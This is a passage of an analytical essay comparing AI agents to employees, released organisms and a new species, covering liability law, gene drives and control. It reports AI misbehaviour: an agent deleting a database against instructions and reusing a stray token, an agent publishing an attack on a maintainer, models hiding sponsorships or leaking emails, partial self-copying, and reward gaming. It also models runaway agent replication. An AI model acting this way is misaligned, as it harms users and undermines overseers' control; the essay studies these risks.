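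Most clerks don't take bribes even when they could get away with it, so the formula describes a worst case. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents are like the clerk with nothing to lose, since they have no assets, reputation or freedom at stake. An agent pursuing a goal may have one thing to lose, the chance to finish, so a threat to switch it off could in principle influence it. Kolt warns against relying on this. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, and an agent that valued money would have a conflict of interest with its user. Designers who gave agents these values would create the same problem that employers use bonuses and penalties to manage.

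### Penalties in training

Developers penalise models during training. Riedl and Desai (2025) describe the usual method in *AI Agents and the Law*. The developer first trains the model on examples of preferred responses. A second program, often trained on human judgements, then scores the model's own responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make low-scoring responses less likely. This changes the model's tendencies directly, so it works even if the model has no property to lose and no fear of punishment. It also affects every copy of the model, whereas sacking a dishonest clerk removes only that clerk.

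Detection still matters, though. Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns the model 1 extra point, and the scoring program deducts 10 points whenever it detects one. By the same arithmetic as the clerk's, training will discourage the shortcut only if the program detects it more than 10% of the time. A model may also learn to avoid the shortcuts the program detects and keep using others.

The threat of a penalty can influence a clerk even in a situation that nobody rehearsed. If he hears that auditors have started checking travel expenses, he can change his behaviour the same afternoon. An agent can also read a new rule in its instructions, but a written ban on destructive commands did not prevent the deletion at PocketOS. The deployer is often the first to learn of misconduct but generally can't retrain the model, so it has to complain to the developer. Penalties in training can therefore largely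 substitute for deterrence when testers can foresee and recognise the misconduct, such as sending threats to debtors. Somebody has to give the developer a reason to keep looking for other kinds of misconduct.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

Kolt argues that all three of the usual ways to control a human agent work less well when the agent is a machine. Incentives weaken because the machine may have no self-interest to appeal to. They may also address the wrong problem. A share of the profits may give a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense a motive to serve them, but when a customer-service program invents an answer to an unfamiliar question, the problem is often a lack of competence, which incentives don't fix. The legal scholar Eliza Mik, reviewing Kolt's article for Jotwell, wonders whether "loyalty" is the right word for software, or whether people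 should speak of sloppy prompts and bad programming.

Monitoring works less well for AI agents because an agent may do more in an hour than its user can review in a week. Kolt cites three American law professors who observe that it is odd to rely on people to check systems designed to improve on human performance. A deployer can use other AI systems to monitor the agent, but they may share its faults. In some respects, though, AI agents are easier to monitor than staff. Kolt acknowledges that developers can make an agent record everything it does, and that researchers can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. For example, a company could give the same agent a thousand staged opportunities to steal and count how often it does.

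Enforcement against a person usually means dismissal, a legal penalty or a damaged reputation. Deleting an AI agent stops that copy, if it doesn't resist and its owner can manage without it. But the deleted agent learns nothing, and its replacement will probably have the same tendencies.

These are good reasons not to rely on punishing the agent, but they don't apply to the people who deploy it. Deployers have money and reputations to protect, and courts can order them to pay, so the law can still use penalties to influence whoever sets the agent's permissions.

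### When an employer pays

Vicarious liability already makes employers liable for wrongs that their human staff commit within the scope of employment. The victim must prove the employee's wrong but does not have to show that the employer was careless. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes this from negligent hiring and negligent supervision, where the employer is liable for its own carelessness.

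Courts have spent two centuries working out what falls within the scope of employment. If a bakery's driver speeds while making deliveries and hits a cyclist, the bakery pays, even if it had told him not to speed. If he makes a short detour to buy a sandwich, it probably still pays. If he takes the van to the seaside for the day, he is on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own", and the cyclist can normally sue only him. Deliberate wrongs can also fall within the scope of employment. A nightclub may have to pay when its doorman punches a guest he is removing, but probably not when he punches a neighbour over a private quarrel.

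The rule does not usually cover independent contractors. A roofer who brings his own tools and decides how to do the job is normally liable for his own mistakes. Courts distinguish contractors from employees largely by how much control the hiring party had over the way the work was done.

Contract law has a related principle called apparent authority. If a company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone may sign for it, the company is bound even if it had privately forbidden that person to sign. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how this might arise with AI. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened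 to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

If the organisers had sued for the full price, they could not have relied on the agent's own assurances, because apparent authority has to come from something the principal, Heyneman, did. He did let the agent write to strangers on his behalf. That may be enough to make him honour a meeting, but it is weak evidence that he had authorised a sponsorship worth 24,000 francs.

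Making the deployer pay for losses its agent causes gives it a reason to take precautions. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 50,000, so the expected loss is 1,000. For 600, the deployer could add backups and narrower permissions, which would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to 250. The precautions would save 750, so a sensible deployer would buy them. But a deployer with only 5,000 in assets can't lose more than that. The precautions would save it only 1.5% of 5,000, or 75, so it would not spend 600 on them. The other 675 of the saving would go to potential victims, who would bear the 45,000 that the deployer can't pay.

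Anonymity has the same effect as poverty. If victims can trace a rich deployer only one time in ten, its expected saving also falls from 750 to 75. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that treats anonymity as the central difficulty. She argues that for two thousand years the law has dealt with non-human legal persons, such as companies and Hindu idols, through human officeholders who can be found and questioned. An AI agent can act without anyone identifiable in that role.

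Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would help with the deployer who has only 5,000. An insurer that covered the whole loss could offer a discount of up to 750 for taking the precautions, provided it could check them. Compulsory insurance would not help much with anonymous deployers, who could fail to buy it. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In many cases, the developer would then share liability.

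### Instruments of their users

In law, an AI agent is not an employee. It is not a legal agent either, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the leading summary of American agency law. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that this passage begins with the words "at present" and cites a single article in support. Since before the *Restatement* appeared, legal scholars have disagreed about whether a computer program can be a legal agent.

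The instrument view works well for simple programs. When a person emails an insult, the act is attributed to that person, not to the email program. But many legal wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended. If an agent writes and sends the insult without being asked, the user may not have intended it, and the agent may be incapable of intent.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a way to close this gap. They would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard, usually the care a reasonable person would take. They argue that, in general, using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Under this approach, Heyneman could not escape a contract merely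 because he had been asleep.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why liability sometimes depends on what a human defendant was thinking. In America, a public figure who sues for libel must show that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A stricter rule would make people afraid to say things worth saying. Programs don't feel this fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them the same protection.

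However, a developer that had to pay for every careless falsehood about a politician might be frightened into training its model to say nothing about politicians. Readers would then lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious libel just because an audience wants to hear it. That is true, but the rule they would drop mostly protects honest mistakes. Their proposal is more persuasive for actions such as payments and deletions, where much less speech is at risk.

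Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as products too. When a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) stays closer to agency law. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and argues that courts can do this without making the system a legal person.

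### Agency law as a list of requirements

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), law professor Deven Desai and computer scientist Mark Riedl, both at Georgia Tech, take a different approach to agency law. They use it to specify which harms to avoid, then look for engineering that avoids them. They see no point in imposing incentives and penalties on software.

One example concerns implied authority. At three in the afternoon, someone tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed this was allowed, and given the urgency, the belief was probably reasonable. AI agents also receive incomplete instructions, so developers could use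 the same test to decide how an agent should fill in the gaps.

The comparison is less helpful when the agent makes a mistake. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who sets a limit of $100 and an agent who spends $150. A human agent would owe the extra $50. Software can't pay it, so the better remedy is to block the payment. Riedl and Desai rely partly on programming interfaces, because the company that runs one can decide which commands to accept. An interface can enforce a limit that a human assistant might ignore. But PocketOS lost its database through one, because Railway had built it to carry out deletions immediately.

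Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first. In an example from the earlier paper, a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the law. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer.

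### Hidden principals

The company with the deal in that example is a "shadow principal", as Lee (2025) uses the term in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*. Developers influence an agent through its design and training, even while it works for somebody else. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, but incomplete. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the term to platforms and advertisers too.

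Such influence has been observed in tests. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also get an agent to serve them. In another study Cheong and colleagues cite, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank account numbers after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.

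Courts have dealt with workers who answer to two employers. When one firm hires out a crane and its driver to another, and the driver injures someone, a judge may have to decide which firm controlled the work at that moment. But both firms know about each other, and witnesses can describe who gave the order. An AI developer influences the model before the user arrives, and the user can't inspect that influence, so if the agent buys the $450 item, the user sees only a purchase within budget.

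Lee wants to adapt agency law's existing tools to deal with developers. At a minimum, this means no longer assuming that the person who typed the instruction was the only one directing the work. If the deployer chose the task and the permissions while the developer's training produced the harmful tendency, there is a reasonable case for making both pay.

### Moffatt and Mobley

Two disputes are often cited as evidence that existing law can handle AI agents. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. A linked page on the site gave the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants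 or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable argument. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.

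The tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website, not as an employee, and the mistake as the airline's own negligence. Riedl and Desai, who approach AI through agency law, likewise classify the case as an "errant tool" problem. The case is good evidence that a company can't disclaim responsibility for what its software tells customers, but weak evidence about vicarious liability, which would have made Air Canada pay however careful it had been. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

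*Mobley v. Workday* concerns legal agency. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley was turned down for every one, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. American laws against workplace discrimination apply to employers, and they count an employer's "agent" as an employer.

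In July 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In her view the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which means that a practice excludes one group more than others, regardless of intent. This fits Ayres and Balkin's advice to judge AI by standards that don't depend on intention.

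The case has not reached a final judgment. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for older applicants nationwide to sue as a group. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The court ruled on a further motion to dismiss in June, but the law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

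The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company with assets and lawyers, and the software is the tool it used to do the work. The ruling is therefore compatible with the *Restatement*'s view of programs as instruments. Employers are usually liable for their agents, but here the agent may be liable for work that employers delegated to it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes a similar possibility for shopping agents, where the customer would be the principal and the software provider would be the legal agent. That would give the customer someone to sue, which treating the AI as an employee does not do on its own.

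### Whether MJ Rathbun was doing its job

Suppose MJ Rathbun had been a human employee with the same instructions, and nobody ordered the attack on Shambaugh. Under the *Restatement*, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when following an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. The operator had told the agent to propose fixes, blog often and answer comments without asking. The agent used the blog it had been told to keep to complain that its code had been refused, and the post was linked from the discussion of that refusal. This suggests that the agent was doing its job, though very badly.

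The operator could answer that the agent's purpose was to contribute to scientific software, and that insulting a maintainer would not help with that. But an employee can serve an employer foolishly and still be within the scope of the job, as the doorman is when he punches a guest. The agent's search for personal information about Shambaugh looks more like a grudge. If a human employee had done the same, a court might ask whether he was still trying to promote the work or had begun acting for personal reasons.

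That distinction is hard to apply to an AI agent because it has no private life. The driver can spend the day at the seaside because he has interests outside his job. MJ Rathbun had only its instructions, its files, the tendencies of its models and whatever it read online. An agent can still act outside its task, however. If a stranger hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the closest comparison is a stolen van, and the owner's liability ought to depend on whether the van was locked. The operator supposes that MJ Rathbun's character file changed after the agent joined Moltbook. Even if it did, the operator had let the agent join and edit the file, and apparently did not check the file.

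Yao recommends using the log of exchanges between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. This is sensible where a log exists and a court can obtain it, but no outsider has seen MJ Rathbun's private logs.

The operator might also claim that the agent was more like an independent contractor, since it chose its own methods and worked almost unsupervised. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, people can avoid it by failing to control their agents. Courts have a good reason to reject the operator's argument. A contractor such as a roofer normally has a business that the victim can sue, but an AI agent has no assets, so treating it as a contractor would leave the victim with no one to sue.

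In the most likely version of events, a human in MJ Rathbun's place would have been acting within the scope of the job, and the employer would have been liable if the post was defamatory. Because the law doesn't recognise software as an employee, Shambaugh would still have to argue that the operator was negligent. The same facts support that argument. Telling a new employee to publish often without asking, and never reading the drafts, would be poor supervision, and there seems to be no good reason to supervise an AI agent less closely.

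Neither argument helps him much while the operator is anonymous. Kolt discusses proposals to give AI agents identifiers, much as cars have number plates. A company that hosts agents could require identifiers, but someone running OpenClaw at home could leave them off.

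## AI as a released organism

People who compare AI agents to released organisms worry about a population that keeps growing after whoever started it has lost control. MJ Rathbun's operator could switch the agent off, but nobody can do that to a species that has settled in a new country. Biologists have more than a century of experience with such populations, because governments have often created them on purpose.

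### Release and sale

A manufacturer that finds a fault in its power saws can stop making them and recall those it has sold, and each saw returned reduces the danger. But removing animals from a breeding population has no lasting effect unless they are removed faster than they breed. If rabbits triple in number each year and hunters kill 60% of them, the population still grows by a fifth, since 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

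Sometimes people want a released organism to persist and spread on its own. When a government introduces an insect to control a weed, it hopes the insect will establish itself after a single release and persist with little further help, as *Using problem formulation for fit‐for‐purpose pre‐market environmental risk assessments of regulated stressors* explains. Governments normally fund this work because an insect that reproduces on its own leaves almost nothing to sell. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) attributes both the risk and the benefit to the insects' ability to reproduce and spread unaided.

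### The record of biological control

Biological control means using one species to suppress another. Its most famous success was against prickly pear, an American cactus that had overrun 24 million hectares of Australia by the 1920s. According to *Adapting to Climate Change with Opuntia*, landowners abandoned enormous areas, and ploughing spread the cactus because broken pieces took root. Australia imported the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars hollow out the cactus, and released about 2.2 billion eggs between 1927 and 1931. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* estimates that the moth cleared about 25 million hectares, roughly the whole infestation.

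The moth was safe in Australia because no cactus is native there, but the Americas have many native cacti. In 1957 the moth's promoters introduced it to the Caribbean island of Nevis to help cattle farmers, and by 1989 it had reached Florida. It has since spread to Texas and North Carolina, as *Reproductive Biology and Rearing Improvements of Apanteles opuntiarum* recounts. Suckling and Sforza rate its effect on one rare Florida cactus as "massive", the worst of five grades on their scale. Mexico, where cacti are an important crop, found the moth on two islands in 2006 and 2007 and eradicated it there with baited traps, sterile insects and the removal of host plants.

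The cane toad did much more harm and little good. In 1935, scientists working for Australian sugar growers brought roughly a hundred toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles damaging the cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they ate many other things and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them. They have since spread across northern Australia into Western Australia.

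A third Australian case began in 1995, when scientists were testing a rabbit-killing virus in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, 3 kilometres off the coast. The virus began spreading between pens on 23 September. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* estimates that it reached the mainland on 1 October, 11 days before anyone found a dead rabbit there, and had travelled more than 300 kilometres inland by 22 October, probably on flies. The authorities had prepared a plan to contain it on the mainland, but the plan failed. Two years later somebody smuggled the virus into New Zealand. Effler (2015), in *Australia's War against Rabbits*, describes farmers there reportedly liquidising dead rabbits in kitchen blenders to spread the virus further, instead of helping the government contain it.

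These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Suckling and Sforza reviewed 512 species that people had released against weeds and found only four (0.8%) that had reduced the populations of other plants. Those plants all belonged to the same genus as the target weed, so biologists could have predicted the damage. Success is much less certain than safety. A summary by the plant-health body EPPO reports some control of 65.7% of targeted weeds. Only about 10% of species introduced against insect pests controlled their target, according to Seehausen (2021).

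The harm rate is reassuring, but it covers only weed control, which excludes the toad, and it includes only harm that somebody noticed. Harm can take decades to appear, since a species may spread slowly. The cactus moth took 32 years to get from Nevis to Florida. A low failure rate is also less reassuring when nobody can reverse the failures, because the damage from one bad release may last as long as the species survives.

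### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene and pass one on at random, so a new gene reaches half the offspring on average. A gene drive is engineered DNA that reaches more than half. If a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching place on the chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template, so both chromosomes end up carrying the drive. The mosquito then passes it to nearly all its offspring.

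Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. If mosquitoes mate at random, a fraction 2q(1 − q) of them inherit one drive copy and one ordinary copy. Half the copies in those mosquitoes are ordinary, which comes to q(1 − q) of all copies in the population. The drive converts a share e of these, called the conversion rate. Its frequency in the next generation is therefore

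q' = q + e q(1 − q).

Starting from 1% with a conversion rate of 0.9, the first step gives 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0189, so the frequency nearly doubles. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive's frequency | 1% | 3.6% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 99.2% |

An ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers has a conversion rate of zero, so it would stay near 1%. The drive passes 99% in about ten generations, or roughly a year for mosquitoes.

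This calculation assumes that the drive doesn't harm its carriers and that no mosquito is resistant to it. But a drive can spread even if it does serious harm. While a harmless drive is rare, each generation multiplies its frequency by about 1.9. If carriers had 40% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, the multiplier would be 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, and the drive would still spread. Some designs rely on this to make a mosquito population collapse, while others spread a gene that blocks the malaria parasite.

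Gene drives have worked well in laboratories. *The Spatial Spread and the Persistence of Gene Drives* reports that malaria mosquitoes passed one on to more than 90% of their offspring. Wild populations mix less evenly than caged ones, and mutations that block a drive can slow or stop its spread. Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, but scientists in Tanzania have engineered mosquitoes with malaria-blocking genes that could work with a drive, according to Think Global Health.

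### Rules for release

Since nobody can count on a recall, most of the rules apply before release. For weed control, the main safeguard is a host-specificity test, in which researchers offer a candidate insect a range of plants in quarantine to see which it will eat and breed on. The test's value depends on which plants regulators care about. In the 1960s, tests on a thistle-eating weevil showed it was safe for North American crops. Regulators at the time gave little weight to native thistles, and the weevil later attacked them.

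A second safeguard is to release the organism in stages. Researchers start with small cages, move to large enclosures and then to small outdoor trials, and stop if something goes wrong. The rabbit virus shows the limit of this approach for anything that spreads well, because it escaped at an early stage and the effect was the same as a full release.

Designers can also make the organism limit its own spread. A "split" drive puts the cutting enzyme and the rest of the drive in different places on the genome, so that only one part gets copied. The other part is inherited normally and becomes rarer if it harms its carriers, and the drive then stops spreading. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* models a design that spreads only if it starts above a certain frequency, so a few mosquitoes straying into the next valley would not be enough to start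 it there. *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* describes a gene that blocks a drive's copying step. This comes closest to a way of stopping a drive after release, but using it would mean releasing another modified mosquito.

Even a careful release needs people's consent. In July 2025 the research consortium Target Malaria obtained biosafety and environmental permits in Burkina Faso, along with the agreement of the villages at its field sites. On 11 August its researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive but were modified to father almost only sons (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*). A week later the government told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August it ended the project. APAnews reports that officials sealed the buildings that held the remaining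 mosquitoes and planned to destroy the insects.

The villages had agreed to the release, but a coalition of Burkinabe campaigners had not, and the government halted the project eleven days after the release, even though its own agencies had approved it. The halt could still be effective because the modification had no way to increase its own frequency in the mosquito population. An effective gene drive would have kept spreading after the laboratory closed.

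Neighbouring countries have an interest too. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms with 173 member states plus the European Union, exporters generally need a country's consent before the first shipment of an organism meant for release there. Third World Network, a group critical of gene drives, argues that this procedure may not work for organisms that cross borders by themselves. The treaty's members have so far responded with guidance on assessing gene drives, which they welcomed in October 2024. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) describes this guidance as voluntary.

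Conservationists are almost evenly divided over whether to allow such releases. In October 2025 a motion before the International Union for Conservation of Nature opposed releasing modified wild organisms "capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems". Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports that members rejected a pause by a single vote and then adopted case-by-case assessment with 88% in favour. Waiting also has a downside, since malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024.

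### Liability for animals and escapes

The law has long held some people liable for harm done by things that escape their control, even if they took care. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a House of Lords case from 1868, water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the judges held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escaped.

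Similar rules apply to animals. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. Dog owners were traditionally liable without fault only if they knew their dog was dangerous, although many American states now make them pay for a first bite too. Under the tiger rule, an AI agent's operator would pay regardless of fault, but the traditional dog rule would require proof that the operator knew of the agent's dangerous tendencies. MJ Rathbun's operator had a file telling the agent not to stand down, which is some evidence of that knowledge if the operator had read it. But these rules mostly cover injuries and property damage, not damage to reputations such as Scott Shambaugh's.

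Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The New Breed* (2022) that people misjudge robots by comparing them with humans, and that animals are a better guide. People have used oxen, dogs and horses for work, war and company without expecting them to replace human beings. Animals also make their own decisions, and societies have found ways to assign responsibility for the results. Biblical law punished the owner of a goring ox much more harshly if he had been warned about the animal. Medieval courts sometimes tried the animals themselves, which WIRED, in an interview with Darling, treats as a mistake to avoid repeating with robots.

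Darling argues persuasively that a thing can choose its actions without being to blame for them. But her comparison of robots to animals can draw attention to the owner and away from the manufacturer. A farmer's ox has no manufacturer to design and update it. Darling knows this, and Times Higher Education's *The New Breed* quotes her blaming "company decisions" rather than robots. A dog breeder who deliberately bred for aggression would be a closer match for an AI developer than the average farmer.

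Animal law also assumes that the animal has a keeper. Nobody keeps the cane toads of Western Australia, so anyone who wants to assign liability for a release has to do so at the time of release. For officially approved releases, however, Australia chose to rule out lawsuits. Beekeepers and graziers found one weed useful and had gone to court to stop scientists from releasing insects against it. Parliament then passed the Biological Control Act 1984, which bars such suits over approved releases but allows a public inquiry beforehand, where people who may lose from a release can be heard.

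### Natural selection among AI systems

Samuel Butler compared machines to evolving species in 1863. The best-known modern version of this comparison comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power.

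*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, bases the argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's claim that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and multiply at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions. Models differ from one another, developers build new ones from the methods and outputs of old ones, and people copy the successful ones more. "Selfish" here describes a system's effect, whether or not the system intended it. One example in the *Overview* is an AI system that reduces human control by helping people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

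Selection can also work faster on software than on animals. A mosquito takes a generation to pass on a useful change, but a developer can update every copy of a model in a day. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a selection pressure that works without breeding, in which developers and users replace AI agents that perform badly.

But Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Bread recipes also vary, get passed on and spread at different rates, and the result is mostly better bread. Dogs evolved under human selection for thousands of years, and most became friendlier to people than wolves are. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, selection should favour whatever people reward, which includes usefulness but may also include flattery and an ability to hide mistakes.

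Hendrycks answers that competition limits people's choices, so a company may adopt a ruthless agent because its rivals have. This resembles Jacques Ellul's argument about efficient techniques. Rules that bind every competitor would weaken the pressure here too. The comparison with wild species is much stronger if AI agents can multiply without anyone choosing to copy them.

### What an AI agent needs to survive

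A released toad finds its own food, but an AI agent needs chips, electricity and usually somebody's account. Even OpenClaw commonly sends each step to a language model in a company's data centre, which the user pays for. If the user stops paying or the company closes the account, the agent stops. In this respect today's agents are more like maize, which can't scatter its own seeds and would soon die out without farmers.

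In tests, some models have completed parts of the process of copying themselves to another machine, generally with access that the researchers provided. A copy would then need hardware to keep running. If a capable model needed eight specialised chips at $2.50 an hour each, the copy would have to earn or steal about $14,400 a month without attracting attention. Smaller models can run on a home computer, where they cost little and are easier to hide, but they are less able to find money and new machines.

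Whether such copies would spread depends on how many new ones each unauthorised copy sets up, on average, before somebody shuts it down. This number works like the multiplier for a gene drive. If the average were 0.5, a hundred copies would lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, adding about 100 in total before the population died out. If it were 1.1, a hundred copies would become more than a thousand after 25 rounds. Defenders can therefore miss some copies as long as they keep the average below one. Better models and cheaper chips both raise that average.

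Once a developer publishes an AI model's files, people can spread them and the developer can't get them back. The closest precedent is the rabbit virus in New Zealand, where people who wanted the virus brought it in despite the official barriers.

### Which rules carry over

The most useful lesson from biological control is to treat the irreversible step as a separate decision. For AI, that step is usually publishing the model's files. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and publish the files only after seeing how people use it. This is a better staged release than biologists had on Wardang Island, provided nobody steals the files and the model can't escape on its own.

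Host-specificity tests carry over less well to AI. They work because an insect that eats one genus of cactus will probably leave wheat alone, and biologists can choose which plants to test by how closely they are related to the target weed. Testers have no similar guide to which tasks a general-purpose agent might harm. An agent that can only sort invoices is a specialist like the moth, but one that can use any program on a computer is closer to a generalist like the toad. The 0.8% harm rate for weed control comes mostly from specialists, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose agents.

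Self-limiting designs have fairly direct equivalents for AI agents. An agent could depend on a password that expires each week and only its owner can renew, or on a prepaid budget that runs out. Like a split drive, it would need a part it can't copy. The agent at PocketOS found a working token in an unrelated file, so that part also has to be something the agent can't find elsewhere.

Consent is harder to arrange for published models than for mosquitoes. The moth that people wanted on Nevis became a problem for Florida 32 years later, but a model published in one country is available in most others within minutes. AI has no equivalent of the Cartagena Protocol that requires anyone to ask those countries first. An agreement modelled on the Protocol's rules for shipments would share their weakness, because people can download a model across a border before the receiving country has given permission.

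Mexico's success against the cactus moth offers a more practical model. The country found the insects while they were confined to two small islands and acted quickly. Companies that rent out computing power are well placed to do the same with AI agents, since they can see which accounts have no identifiable customer and which start many copies of the same model. They can't see what runs on a home computer, so they would need to find a runaway agent while it still depended on rented machines.

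## AI as a new kind of mind or species

People who describe AI as a new species disagree a good deal about what they mean. They are usually thinking of its intelligence, although a species can spread without intelligence, as the cane toad did when it overran northern Australia by breeding. Some expect AI to compete with humans for control of the world, while others suspect that it has experiences, or soon will, and that people may therefore owe it something. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hopeful and fearful forecasters alike treat AI as something like a separate species.

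### Suleyman's digital species

In a TED talk, Mustafa Suleyman (2024), a DeepMind co-founder who was then running Microsoft's AI division, proposed describing AI as "something like a new digital species". He had found that his stock descriptions, such as "a general-purpose technology like steam", sounded defensive. He argued that tools are entirely subject to human control, whereas AI systems converse, remember, form simple plans and can act autonomously if people let them. But he asked the audience not to take the species label too literally, and by the end he said that AI distils everything humans have made and in that sense "isn't a new species at all".

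The comparison is weakest on reproduction. When the host, Chris Anderson, remarked that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, Suleyman called this a weakness of the framing. He thought AI would replicate itself only if engineers designed it to, and that they shouldn't. But a capable general-purpose agent may be able to copy itself without being specially designed to.

Suleyman (2025), in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, predicts "seemingly conscious AI", which would combine fluent speech, a personality, a long memory and apparent desires. He thinks developers could build it within two or three years, mostly with existing methods, and sees no evidence that today's systems are conscious. He fears that people will believe AI systems are conscious and campaign for their rights, or even, as he adds in The Japan Times' *The conscious AI is coming* (2025), their citizenship.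 He calls research on the welfare of AI models "premature, and frankly dangerous", and wants companies to design in moments that break the illusion of consciousness.

Suleyman's views are consistent, since a species need not be conscious. But people who have heard him describe AI as a new species with a personality are probably more willing to believe it has feelings. The illusion will also be hard to design out because, as he accepts, much of an agent's usefulness comes from its memory and its ability to act without constant approval.

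### Clark's creature and Anthropic's constitution

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recalls seeing monsters in the dark as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he argues, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". One of his examples is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to score points in a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it found a spot where it could collect the same points again and again, and it kept crashing and catching fire.

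Clark says his fears and policy ideas don't depend on whether AI is sentient. He is afraid because developers grow these systems rather than design them, and can neither fully explain nor predict the result. His proposals are mild by comparison. He wants the public to force companies to share data about AI's effects on jobs and mental health, and to publish details about misaligned systems. Someone who thought AI was only a tool could support these proposals.

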